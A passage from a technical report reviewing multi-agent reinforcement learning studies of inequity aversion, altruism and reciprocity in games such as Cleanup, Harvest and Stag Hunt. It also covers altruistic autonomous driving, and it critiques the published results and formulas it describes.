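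Crowding out doesn't automatically carry over to learning agents either. If an agent's reward is the sum of its environment reward, a payment and *w* times the rewards of others, then the payment can't change *w*. The agent doesn't consider why it was taxed or treat the tax as an excuse for selfishness, so the residual tax of (1 − *w*)*h* is correct. But an agent that values reciprocity compares what a partner did with what the partner could have done, and introducing a fine changes both. Partners who cooperate only to avoid the fine no longer seem kind, and the agent may stop returning their cooperation, as Fehr and Rockenbach's trustees did. Crowding out could also happen if the designer trains the preference itself and the payment alters what the agent learns to value.

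The results about groups carry over more readily to learning agents, because the decline under imperfect matching and the losses from punishment depend on how members respond to each other, not on what they feel.

The human evidence also applies directly when artificial agents deal with people. If a company's agent threatens customers or suppliers with penalties, they may cooperate less than they would have without the threat, even if the agent's objective takes careful account of their interests.

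## Simulations with inequity-averse learning agents

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares players' payoffs at the end of a game, but an agent in Cleanup or Harvest collects its reward in small amounts over 1,000 steps. If one agent eats an apple at step 10 and another does so at step 12, comparing their rewards step by step would show two inequalities, although the agents have done equally well. Hughes and colleagues worked around this problem in 2018, and later studies have reused, tested and amended their method.

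### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

Each agent has a running total of its rewards, called a trace, which shrinks by a constant factor at every step before the latest reward is added:

eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t).

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less in learning, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The agent learns from a "subjective reward", which applies the inequity formula to the traces of all *N* agents:

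uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − [α/(N − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

The published equation has misplaced indices in the β term, which later papers correct. Hughes and colleagues use "guilt" as shorthand for the β penalty and "envy" for the α penalty.

They got their best results with β = 0.05 and α = 5. This β is far below the 0.4 that cooperation requires in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but an agent is penalized for the same apple many times. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) sets γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.9, so γλ is 0.891. An apple then adds 1 to the trace at first, 0.891 a step later, 0.794 after that, and so on. These amounts sum to 1/(1 − γλ), or about 9.2. A β of 0.05 therefore has an accumulated weight of 0.46, and an agent that is ahead of all the others loses nearly half the value of every apple it eats. Similarly, an α of 5 grows to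 about 46, more than ten times the highest α in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution.

The multiplier depends heavily on the rate of decay. If γλ were 0.95, the multiplier would be 20, and a β of 0.05 would have an accumulated weight of 1. Hughes and colleagues don't print their values of γ and λ, so we can't work out how strong their agents' preferences were. Some later papers use a different formula under the same name. For example, *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* prints it with raw rewards and no trace, so nothing accumulates in that version.

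Hughes and colleagues checked that their learners behaved as the economic model predicts by putting two agents in separate rooms, where they could affect each other only by pressing buttons. Agents averse to being ahead gave apples to the other agent, even out of their own supply. Agents averse to being behind removed apples from a richer agent, although they gained nothing by it. Selfish learners had no reason to press any button and didn't.

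### Guilt in Cleanup

In Cleanup, groups of five selfish learners did badly, and groups of five agents averse to being ahead did much better. In the latter groups, two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high. Aversion to being behind brought no improvement.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to the behavior each penalty encourages. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty fastest by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others to eat. An agent that is behind can fine those ahead of it, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive to them.

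The paper's supplement offers a more formal argument. In these games defecting pays best over any short enough period. Suppose that over such a period a defector earns *d* and a cooperator earns a smaller amount *c*, whatever the others do. If a share *s* of a large group cooperates, the average payoff is *d* − *s*(*d* − *c*), so a defector is ahead of the average by *s*(*d* − *c*). Let *g* be the weight on guilt, for which the supplement uses the wrong one of its two letters. Defecting is then worth

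d − g s(d − c),

while cooperating is still worth *c*, because a cooperator is never ahead. Cooperating therefore pays better if

s > 1/g.

With *g* = 2, more than half of the group has to cooperate before cooperation is worthwhile. In a group of five, each cooperator needs at least three of the other four to cooperate, so the group can tolerate only one selfish member. This fits the finding that almost the whole group must share the aversion. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

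Since *s* can't be greater than 1, the condition requires *g* to be above 1. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such weights, and *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) also keeps guilt below 1 in its two-player version of their model. The condition requires so much guilt because the argument leaves out any benefit the others get from cooperation, so a cooperator's only reason to give up *d* − *c* is to shrink its lead over them.

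Cleaning does help others, and this lowers the guilt required. Suppose an agent that is ahead of everyone gives up one apple to clean, and the others get *B* more apples between them before its lead has faded from the traces. Its average lead falls by 1 + *B*/(*N* − 1), so cleaning is worthwhile if

g > 1/[1 + B/(N − 1)].

If the other four members of a group of five get four more apples between them, any *g* above 1/2 is enough. If the accumulated weight is 0.46, they need to get about 4.7 more. The main text's explanation, that cleaning provides apples for the others, can therefore account for cooperation at moderate levels of guilt, unlike the supplement's argument.

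The argument also treats payoffs as linear, which puzzled one reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues. In Cleanup, nobody eats until somebody cleans, so at first nobody is ahead and the guilt penalty is zero. Some agents have to discover cleaning by trial and error before guilt can sustain it. The argument also leaves out envy. If cooperators also mind being behind, the required share of cooperators rises to (1 + α)/(α + *g*), which is 2/3 instead of 1/2 when *g* = 2 and α = 1.

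Too much guilt can also stop agents from harvesting. If *g* is above 1, an agent that is ahead of everyone loses more than it gains by eating another apple. It can avoid the penalty by cleaning, but also by simply not eating. When Mohamed and colleagues trained agents of the same type in five-agent Cleanup, those with a strong guilt penalty harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs, so the search for the best weights settled on a weak penalty. They attribute this to the trace recording only past rewards. An agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. Adding a forecast of each agent's future rewards helped when agents could see the whole map, but when they could see only part of it, the forecast made them react to reward gaps that weren't there.

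Weak guilt may not produce much cleaning. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of inequity-averse agents in Cleanup, and both agents learned to clean in only three of ten runs. In a harder version, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both cleaned in two of ten. More often, one agent cleaned while the other ate, and the free rider reduced the inequality by leaving some apples for the cleaner. The pairs' total reward was 0.14 per step, compared with 0.12 for selfish agents. But Wei and colleagues don't report the agents' α and β, so poor tuning could explain the result.

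Guilt leaves agents exploitable even where it works. A reviewer asked for the payoffs of each type of agent in mixed groups, but the published results for Cleanup and Harvest cover only the group as a whole, so we can't tell how much a selfish agent gains by joining a group of guilt-averse agents, or how much the others lose.

### Envy and fines in Harvest

In Harvest, where agents have to show restraint, a group in which all five agents were averse to being ahead did only slightly better than selfish learners. Aversion to being behind did much more to improve the collective return, the number of apples eaten and how long the apples lasted. A single agent with this aversion was enough, because it fined the other four when they overharvested. Hughes and colleagues think aversion to being ahead works poorly here because an agent's lead depends on how the apples around it are arranged, which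 changes quickly.

One enforcer can have such a large effect because each hit carries a fine of 50 points. A 2% chance of being hit is therefore enough to cancel the gain from eating an apple.

The subjective reward also determines when an enforcer has a reason to fire. Suppose that α = 5, traces decay at Demir and colleagues' rate, and none of the other four agents is behind the enforcer. Firing lowers the enforcer's reward by 1, which also puts it 1 further behind each of the three agents it doesn't hit. Leaving aside any effect on the target's later behaviour, it therefore gains from a hit only if the target's trace is more than about 3 above its own. The hit lowers the target's trace by 50, and this drop takes about 34 steps to shrink to 1. For most of that time, the enforcer has no reason to fine the same agent again.

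As in the public-good game, the enforcer responds to how far ahead an agent is, not to how much harm it has done. An agent that eats ten apples from a dense patch gets further ahead than one that eats the last apple in a sparse patch, but a Pigouvian tax would charge the second agent much more.

The group in Harvest also lost huge amounts to fines, which is why Hughes and colleagues call its cooperation "grossly inefficient". A tax of 50 would deter a selfish learner just as well, and the group would lose nothing if the money went back to its members. The threat of a fine isn't enough for learners, because they have to experience fines to find out what provokes one.

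The supplement's argument about envy explains why so few enforcers are needed. It assumes that every agent's payoff falls in proportion to the gap between the average payoff and a cooperator's payoff, which is (1 − *s*)(*d* − *c*). For cooperators the loss comes mainly from envy, and for defectors from the fines that envious agents impose. If *k* is the difference between the defectors' weight on this gap and the cooperators' weight, cooperating pays better as long as

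s < 1 − 1/k.

With *k* = 5, agents are better off cooperating until 80% of the group does, even if nobody cooperates at the start. Guilt can sustain cooperation only when many agents already cooperate, whereas envy has its strongest effect when few do.

But the argument depends on the assumption that fines fall mainly on defectors, and the subjective reward gives agents a reason to fine anyone who is ahead. Hughes and colleagues suggest that staying away from an enforcer may be cooperative in Harvest, because it leaves apples uneaten, and that enforcers avoid fining one another for fear of retaliation.

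In a later simulation, fear of retaliation didn't stop agents from attacking one another. When Mohamed and colleagues trained seven inequity-averse agents in their version of Harvest, the agents either nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the average collective return was −1,935. About 38 hits per episode, at 51 points each, would produce that loss if the agents ate no apples. The formula makes this outcome likely when every agent is averse to being behind. A hit puts its target up to 50 points behind the rest, which gives the target a strong reason to fire at them. A lone enforcer among selfish agents doesn't face this danger, because selfish agents gain nothing by firing back.

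Inequity-averse agents also did poorly in Wei and colleagues' two-agent Harvest. Pairs of them earned 0.43 per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish pairs, and had eaten nearly all the apples by the end of an episode. Mohamed and colleagues found that agents with access to one another's true rewards did worse as the group grew. They suggest this is because an agent in a larger group has more others who can out-earn it.

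These results don't refute the original ones, because the maps, group sizes and learning algorithms all differ. But they suggest that the success of envy in Harvest depends on conditions that nobody has yet identified.

### Why the timing of the penalty matters

Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion works largely by making the consequences of defecting easier to learn. In Harvest, an agent that strips a patch of apples is rewarded at once, but the resulting shortage builds up over hundreds of steps. By then all the agents have taken many other actions, so it is hard to learn which one caused the loss. This is the temporal credit assignment problem, and an inequity penalty avoids much of it because the agent receives the penalty while it is still eating.

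They tested this by delivering the penalties late, which removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup and of envy in Harvest. An agent's total penalty over an episode stays nearly the same under the delay, so its long-run incentives should barely change. The delay mainly makes it harder for the learning algorithm to connect a penalty with the action that caused it, so the result is good evidence that timing matters.

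This result is weaker evidence for inequity aversion in particular, because almost any extra reward or penalty would be less useful if it arrived late. A charge on picking apples in sparse areas would also arrive immediately and be tied more closely to the harm, but the experiment didn't include one.

Hughes and colleagues also didn't compare their agents with agents trained on the group's total reward. The same reviewer asked why a designer who controls every agent shouldn't simply train them that way. Hughes and colleagues answer in their supplement that the total includes many rewards unrelated to an agent's own actions, which makes learning harder, especially in large groups. They add that agents trained on a group reward may become too dependent on their particular partners, and that the total may be unavailable for privacy reasons. But the privacy objection applies equally to inequity-averse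 agents, because they observe every agent's trace. Anybody who knows γλ can recover an agent's latest reward by subtracting γλ times its previous trace from its current one.

### Agents with unequal opportunities

The inequity formula penalises any gap in rewards, whether it comes from free riding or from differences between the agents. Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner always serves five extra years because of an earlier conviction. If he defects against a cooperator, he serves five years and the cooperator serves three. The formula then applies a guilt penalty to the cooperator for serving less time, although the other prisoner has just exploited him.

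Demir and colleagues looked for the same effect in two simulated games. In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Their version of Harvest has ten agents and a beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. When all the agents were alike, inequity-averse learning did better than selfish learning in both games.

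Inequity aversion worked much less well when the agents differed from one another. In one version of Harvest, an apple was worth 0.5 to half of the agents and 1.5 to the rest. The low-reward agents received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. The apples lasted well among the high-reward agents, so measuring sustainability for that group alone would have made this look like a success. In another version, half of the agents had a wider beam. Inequity aversion raised returns compared with selfish learning but widened the gap between the two types.

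The remedy that Demir and colleagues propose is to measure each agent's trace against the lowest and highest values it has reached so far:

(current trace − lowest trace) / (highest trace − lowest trace).

They also give each type of agent its own multiplier for α and β. Each agent observes the normalised traces of only the agents it can see, and those agents pass on their latest information about the rest. With all three changes, both types in the unequal Harvest game harvested actively and used the beam less. In Coins, the agents learned more quickly to collect only coins of their own colour.

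This removes the need for a central record of everyone's rewards, but the agents have to report their own position honestly. An agent could gain by claiming to be worse off than it is if this made its partners hold back. The new measure also changes what counts as fair, because it treats two agents at the top of their own ranges as equal even if one earns three times as much as the other.

The trace can also miss unfairness that persists across episodes, because it restarts with each one. In Mohamed and colleagues' Escape Room experiments, every group that learned to open the door initially left the same agents at the lever in every episode. A longer record of rewards made the agents share the work but reduced their total reward.

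All these methods require the designer to tune weights. Demir and colleagues searched for the best weights in the symmetric games and selected an α of 0.05 in Coins and 3 in Harvest, and their correction adds multipliers that range from 4 to 13.5. Hughes and colleagues concede that the designer must also choose how many agents should have each aversion, especially when the game treats agents unequally. A designer can search for good values only by training the whole group many times, which requires either control over every agent or a simulator that predicts how the others will learn.

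## Simulations with altruistic learning agents

Guilt sustained cooperation in Cleanup only when nearly the whole group shared it. But a single altruistic agent can sometimes improve the outcome, and even get a higher reward itself. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) showed this for games in which cooperating gives the highest payoff if the partner also cooperates, but a large loss if she doesn't.

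### One altruist in a Stag Hunt

In a Stag Hunt, two players each choose to hunt a stag or gather mushrooms. Suppose each gets 2 if both hunt, a gatherer gets 1 whatever the other player does, and a lone hunter gets −2 because the stag gores him. It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt, and also for both to gather.

Which equilibrium the players reach depends on their initial beliefs. A selfish player who thinks his partner will hunt with probability *p* expects 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from hunting, so he hunts if *p* is at least 3/4. If both players start above 3/4, each sees the other hunt and becomes more confident. If both start below it, they settle on gathering and earn half as much. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on whose belief crosses 3/4 first. The set of initial beliefs that lead to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction.

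An altruist also considers what his gathering would do to a partner who hunts. She would get −2 instead of 2, a loss of 4. He therefore hunts if

p ≥ 3 / [4(1 + w)],

which is 3/8 for a full altruist (*w* = 1). The table shows what follows if the players' starting beliefs are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Players | Both hunt from the start | Depends on who adapts first | Both gather from the start |
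|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| One altruist, one selfish | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| Two altruists | 39% | 47% | 14% |

An altruist who hunts gives a selfish partner a reason to hunt too, and once she does, the altruist earns 2 instead of 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that more altruism in either player always enlarges the basin of attraction of joint hunting. If gatherers do better when their partner hunts, enough altruism removes the gathering equilibrium. Altruism can't remove it in this example, because a lone hunter does nothing for his partner. A planner could remove it by promising lone hunters slightly more than 3, and would pay nothing once both players hunted. But the planner would need money and authority, while a player can adopt altruism without anyone's permission.

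In simulations with pairs of learning agents, making one agent fully altruistic helped almost as much as making both fully altruistic, though neither guaranteed success. One altruist helped less reliably in groups of five. When four players interacted only with a central fifth player, making the central player altruistic greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. A single altruist had little influence when all five interacted with one another.

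Altruism helped even less in a game where five players chose how much effort to make and everyone's benefit depended on the lowest choice. Groups coordinated poorly even when all five were altruists. If two players tie for the lowest effort, neither helps anybody by working harder alone, so altruism gives neither a reason to do so. The three full altruists who all stay put in Escape Room face the same obstacle.

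The effect of altruism also depends on agents' early experience. In one grid game, an agent gained 1 point by picking a young plant, while picking a mature plant gave both agents 2 points. Agents that moved at random often picked mature plants and so learned that waiting was worthwhile, and making one agent altruistic was enough to help. In another game, a stag moved towards the nearest agent, which usually met it alone and lost points. Even an altruist then learned to avoid the stag, so making one agent altruistic helped little.

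### Why the same method fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma

The altruist succeeds in a Stag Hunt because a selfish partner's best reply to hunting is to hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish partner's best reply to cooperation is to defect, which leaves the altruist with less than if he were selfish too. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium between an altruist and a selfish partner in that game, so it has no basin of attraction for altruism to enlarge.

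Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that a partner may exploit an altruist in a social dilemma, and that altruism can also fail in a Stag Hunt if the partner doesn't adapt quickly enough.

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained agents with a range of orientations, then trained a selfish agent to play against them. They used longer versions of three games, in which players walk around collecting tokens for cooperation or defection before they interact. In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, the selfish agent learned to adjust its behaviour to its partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which had the same payoffs as the one in this report, it learned a single policy for all partners. We would expect this of a learner that earns more by defecting against altruists and egoists alike.

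### Groups with mixed orientations

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target angle θ\* and penalised it for departing from that target:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − k |θ\* − θᵢ|, where θᵢ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

Here *k* is the strength of the preference. This formula differs from the weighted sum that usually defines social value orientation. Under the weighted sum, an agent at 45° values its own reward and the others' equally and always wants them to have more. Under this formula, an agent with a target of 45° wants everyone to have the same, so it dislikes being either ahead or behind. McKee and colleagues compare this agent to an inequity-averse one. The angle ignores the size of the rewards, so it is the same whether everyone has one apple or 300.

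The agents trained in populations of 30, with a new group of five drawn for each episode. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies when an agent eats the last apple in it. In the mixed populations, the targets had a standard deviation of about 6 to 11 degrees. The table gives the average collective return.

| Target angles | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
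|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 319 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

In Cleanup, the mixed population with an average of 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists, but in HarvestPatch it earned less than they did. McKee and colleagues argue that diversity helped because agents who meet many kinds of partner learn policies that work in more situations.

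The comparison can't establish this, because it includes no uniform population at 75°. The gain might come from the lower average, which leaves agents with some interest in their own apples. We can compare a mixed population with a uniform one with the same average only at 45°. There, both earned almost nothing in Cleanup, and the gap of 98 in HarvestPatch is well within the variation between mixed populations.

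The uniform altruists also shared badly. They earned a lot in total, but most of it went to a small part of the population.

A designer can also limit whom an agent cares about. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) placed agents in a network and had them value only certain neighbours' rewards. The choice of neighbours changed how often agents fined one another in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Cleanup. Gao and Ventresca set out to describe such behaviour, so we can't tell from their experiments which networks would solve a dilemma.

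### Idle agents

In theory, a group of full altruists has an equilibrium at the social optimum. Learners often fail to find it, because an agent that learns from the group's total reward also receives credit for outcomes it did not affect.

Suppose seven agents collect apples, and each agent's harvest varies independently between episodes with a standard deviation of 10. An agent that learns from its own apples needs about 16 episodes to estimate the average return from a course of action to within 2.5. The group's total has a standard deviation of about 26, so an agent that learns from the total needs about 112 episodes, seven times as many. Until then, luck has a large influence on what the agent learns. If it stands still while the others happen to do well, the algorithm makes it more likely to stand still again.

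Idleness is sometimes reasonable for an altruistic agent. If two agents already eat apples as fast as the apples grow, a third adds nothing to the total by joining them, so a full altruist has no reason to join. A selfish agent would compete for the apples, which would divide them more evenly without producing any more.

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) observed clearly wasteful idleness when they trained seven agents in Cleanup on the group's total reward. Only two learned to harvest, while the rest cleaned the river or did nothing, and the group's harvest levelled off at about 40 apples per episode. Groups trained on a fairer objective reached about 120.

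Xu and colleagues' agents may have needed more training. They trained for 300,000 steps, in episodes of only 100 steps. Mohamed and colleagues trained their benevolent agents for 5 million steps in a five-agent version of Cleanup, and those agents gathered six times as many apples as selfish ones.

McKee and colleagues describe a different version of the problem, in which some agents neglect their own harvest and do the group's unrewarded work instead. These agents behave the same way even with very different partners, so they haven't learned to judge when their work is needed.

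A Pigouvian tax can avoid much of the noise, because it turns an agent's reward into *W* − *B*, the group's total minus what the others would have earned if the agent had taken some harmless action. If the planner can calculate *B* for the same episode, the other agents' luck appears in both terms and largely cancels. But to calculate *B*, the planner has to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which is difficult.

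### Valuing gains in proportion

Xu and colleagues' fairer objective applies a logarithm to each payoff:

Uᵢ = ln xᵢ + w Σⱼ≠ᵢ ln xⱼ.

Doubling a poor agent's payoff then counts as much as doubling a rich one's. With *w* = 1, every agent tries to maximise the product of all payoffs.

Let *R* be the payoff from mutual cooperation, *T* the payoff of a lone defector and *S* that of a lone cooperator. Xu and colleagues show that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a two-player dilemma if

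w ≥ ln(T/R) / ln(R/S).

If *T* is no greater than *R*, as in a Stag Hunt, any *w* is enough.

The condition requires positive payoffs, but the lone cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 0. If we add 1 to every payoff, the required *w* is 0.29, compared with 2/3 for ordinary altruism. If we add 10, it rises to 0.55. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't affect an ordinary altruist, but it changes the *w* required here, so a designer who uses this formula has to choose the zero point carefully.

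The condition also doesn't rule out mutual defection, which remains an equilibrium until *w* reaches 0.63 if 1 is added to each payoff. Between 0.29 and 0.63, the logarithm turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which the players may both cooperate or both defect, depending on what each expects the other to do. Ordinary altruists with an intermediate *w* have an equilibrium in which one defects while the other cooperates.

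In games with many steps, Xu and colleagues take the logarithm of each agent's expected total reward. The learning rule then divides any gain to an agent by that agent's expected total, so an extra apple counts ten times as much when it goes to an agent with an expected total of 10 apples as when it goes to one with 100. The division also shrinks the other agents' reward signals, which reduces the noise that makes agents idle.

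All seven agents collected similar numbers of apples under this objective. Of the weights Xu and colleagues tried with the more reliable of two learning algorithms, 0.7 worked best and full altruism (*w* = 1) worked worst. They suggest that agents with *w* = 1 still face a milder form of the shared-reward problem, while those with *w* = 0.2 have too little incentive to clean. The best weight for a learner can therefore be lower than the theoretically recommended one.

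The test was easy, though. Xu and colleagues say that apples regrew too quickly for seven agents to create real scarcity. They also have no proof that their algorithms converge.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

The altruists in these experiments can all read one another's rewards. Mohamed and colleagues instead designed agents that estimate one another's rewards, each using a model of its own rewards. The model predicts a reward from what an agent saw, what it did and what it saw next. Each agent also keeps a memory of its own rewarded moments, so that it doesn't forget what an apple is worth after it has switched to cleaning.

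The agents use these estimates in one of two ways. The first adds a social preference to the agent's reward, as in the earlier studies. The second leaves the reward unchanged and adjusts how strongly the agent reinforces each action. If the others do better than the agent's forecasts implied, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action it took. Mohamed and colleagues combined both methods with inequity aversion, with social value orientation and with plain benevolence, which adds a multiple of the others' average outcome to the agent's own.

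In Escape Room with five agents, selfish learners earned about 0, inequity-averse agents that used estimates earned the maximum of 17, and benevolent ones earned 15.7. An agent that has left through the door has learned that doing so gives a reward of 10, so it can recognise the benefit when another agent leaves.

The longer record of rewards described in the previous section stopped the same three agents from losing reward at the lever in every episode. The poorest inequity-averse agent then gained about 1.3 per episode instead of losing 1, but the total fell to 13.1. The agents had learned to share the work but not whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever at the first step about 35% of the time, apparently independently of the others, so exactly three pulled it in only 18% of episodes. Payments would avoid this loss because the roles could stay fixed. If the two agents that leave each paid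 6.6 into a pot for the three at the lever, all five would end with 3.4 and the total would still be 17.

The next table shows the results for five agents in Cleanup. Nash welfare is high only if the group both produces a lot and shares it.

| Preference | Source of others' rewards | Apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolence | True rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
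| Benevolence | Estimates, added to reward | 1,512 | 85 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Estimates, in policy update | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates with a forecast, added to reward | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

The inequity-averse agents that relied on estimates gathered about 12% fewer apples than the benevolent agents with true rewards but shared them far more evenly. A benevolent cleaner values the apples that others eat, and its objective does not penalise it for eating none. A payment from the eaters to the cleaners could correct this inequality without any agent changing roles.

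Agents don't necessarily become fairer when they can't see one another's rewards. Benevolent agents that added estimates of others' rewards to their own left the poorest agent with nothing, just as those with true rewards did. They shared better only when the estimates were used in the policy update. The inequity-averse agents that used estimates also had a forecast of each agent's future rewards, which those with true rewards lacked, so the forecast could explain any difference in fairness.

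The 12% figure is also uncertain. Over eight runs, the 95% intervals were 1,530 ± 289 and 1,353 ± 93, so fairness may not have reduced the number of apples gathered in this setting. The reduction was much larger in other settings, where the inequity-averse groups with estimates and a forecast gathered about 34% fewer apples than the benevolent groups when there were three agents, and about 61% fewer when there were seven.

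In their version of Harvest, also with seven agents, benevolence helped the poorest even less. Groups with access to true rewards gathered 657 apples, three times as many as selfish groups, but one agent took about 560 of them. The poorest agent got less than one apple, compared with 28 in the selfish groups. Groups that used estimates in the policy update gathered 416 apples, and their poorest agent got about 8. Nash welfare was highest in a control group whose agents ignored the others and only had their own rewards rescaled.

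### Limited sight and different tastes

In these tests, every agent could see the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues repeated them with agents that saw only the 15-by-15 area around themselves. The inequity-averse agents that had shared well in Cleanup now gathered no apples, or about 400 if they could remember what they had seen. Their reward estimates were still accurate, correlating at 0.98 or higher with the true rewards. The forecast caused the failure. Agents with true rewards gathered 573 apples without it and none with it.

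Benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update did much better, gathering about 1,280 apples without a memory and 1,725 with one. Benevolent agents with true rewards gathered more in both cases but again left the poorest agent with nothing. When Mohamed and colleagues doubled the training time in Harvest for agents with a memory, only the benevolent agents with true rewards kept improving, and one version of them left the poorest agent better off than any group that used estimates.

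An agent's estimates of others' rewards can also be wrong because others have different tastes. In another Cleanup test, an apple was worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the other three, a difference an agent can't detect if it judges others by its own rewards. The groups that used estimates still shared more evenly than those that used true rewards. In the benevolent groups, the poorest agent earned 101 with estimates and 1 with true rewards. In the inequity-averse groups, it earned 224 with estimates and 117 with true rewards.

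No group took the difference in value into account, even when the agents could see it. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and so earned about twice as much. Because the agents with full information ignored the difference, the test can't show how much harm comes from not knowing about it. But a group would have earned more in total if those two had eaten more and the others had cleaned. A price for apples would produce that division of labor without any agent knowing another's tastes, since the agents that valued apples more would pay more for them.

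The method has other limits as a replacement for payments. An agent no longer needs to know the others' rewards, but it must know what they observe during training, and rival companies are unlikely to share their machines' camera feeds. Every member of a group also had the same kind of preference, so the experiments don't show how much a selfish agent would gain by joining.

### Giving way in traffic

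A driver who lets another car merge saves the other driver a few seconds, and may have only a second or two to decide. The drivers can't agree on a price in that time, and no authority could measure and charge for every such delay. An automated car with a built-in preference for helping other drivers can yield without any transaction.

Suppose slowing down delays the automated car by 2 seconds and saves the merging car 10. The automated car gives way if its altruism weight is at least 0.2, an angle of about 11 degrees. But if six cars behind it also lose 2 seconds each, giving way adds 14 seconds of delay to save 10. A car that weights everyone's time equally keeps going, while one that takes only the merging car into account still slows down. The designer therefore has to decide whose time the car should count.

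In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), Wilko Schwarting and colleagues used social value orientation mainly to predict what people will do. Their system estimates a human driver's orientation from how she drives, uses it to predict whether she will give way, and plans the automated car's path accordingly. Accounting for drivers' orientations reduced errors in predicting their paths by 25%. The team also simulated lane merges and left turns across oncoming traffic.

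Behrad Toghi and colleagues used reinforcement learning in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) to train simulated automated cars whose rewards also depended on how the human-driven vehicles around them fared. On a motorway with a merging lane, these cars achieved more successful merges and better traffic flow than selfish automated cars did.

Driving suits this approach because a car can estimate another car's delay from that car's speed and position, without access to anybody's reward. It can't measure how much the delay matters to the people in the other car, which is the same limitation as with the apples. A toll handles this better, since drivers in a hurry can choose to pay for the faster road.

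Human drivers can also learn to exploit cars that always give way by cutting in front of them. An automated car that estimates other drivers' orientations could refuse to give way to those who never do so. Its behavior would then depend on how others behave, which a fixed altruism weight doesn't allow.

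## Simulations with reciprocating learning agents

A reciprocating agent helps partners who help it and stops helping those who don't, which makes it harder to exploit than an altruist. Computer scientists have built such agents in several ways but have tested most of them only in two-player games.

### Reciprocity as a preference and as a strategy

An agent may return a kindness because it values doing so, as in Rabin's model and its successors, or because it expects to gain from its partner's later cooperation. In the last round of a game, an agent that values reciprocity still returns a kindness, but a selfish agent doesn't, because there is no later cooperation to gain from.

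The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose a selfish player faces tit-for-tat, and each round is followed by another with probability δ. If she defects once and then returns to cooperation, she gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. Cooperating throughout is at least as good for her if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, which means δ is at least 2/3. Tit-for-tat can thus make cooperation worthwhile even for a partner with a *w* of zero.

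Selfish learners rarely find such strategies on their own. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained pairs of selfish learners on a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasted 20 rounds on average. The learners could remember the previous round, which is all that tit-for-tat requires. They cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation dominant, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

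A selfish agent that learns to influence its partner may still have no reason to use that influence for mutual benefit. *Opponent shaping* means choosing one's behaviour to steer what another agent learns. In one test from *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a shaping agent led its partner to mutual cooperation in every run, but the experimenters had changed the shaper's payoffs so that it scored highest when both agents cooperated.

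### Why tit-for-tat does not carry over

An agent can play tit-for-tat only if it can tell which moves count as cooperation. In Coins, where taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points, a step to the left may be cooperative or selfish, depending on which coin it leads to. In Harvest, the damage from eating an apple may appear only hundreds of steps later. A partner may also act out of sight, and an agent that sees only the current screen can't tell who took the last coin.

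Two cooperative agents may also do the same job in different ways. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested an agent that treated any departure from its own cooperative policy as a defection and never cooperated again after one. In Coins, pairs of these agents earned 2 points each, the same as selfish pairs, while cooperative pairs earned 68 each.

### Switching between two policies

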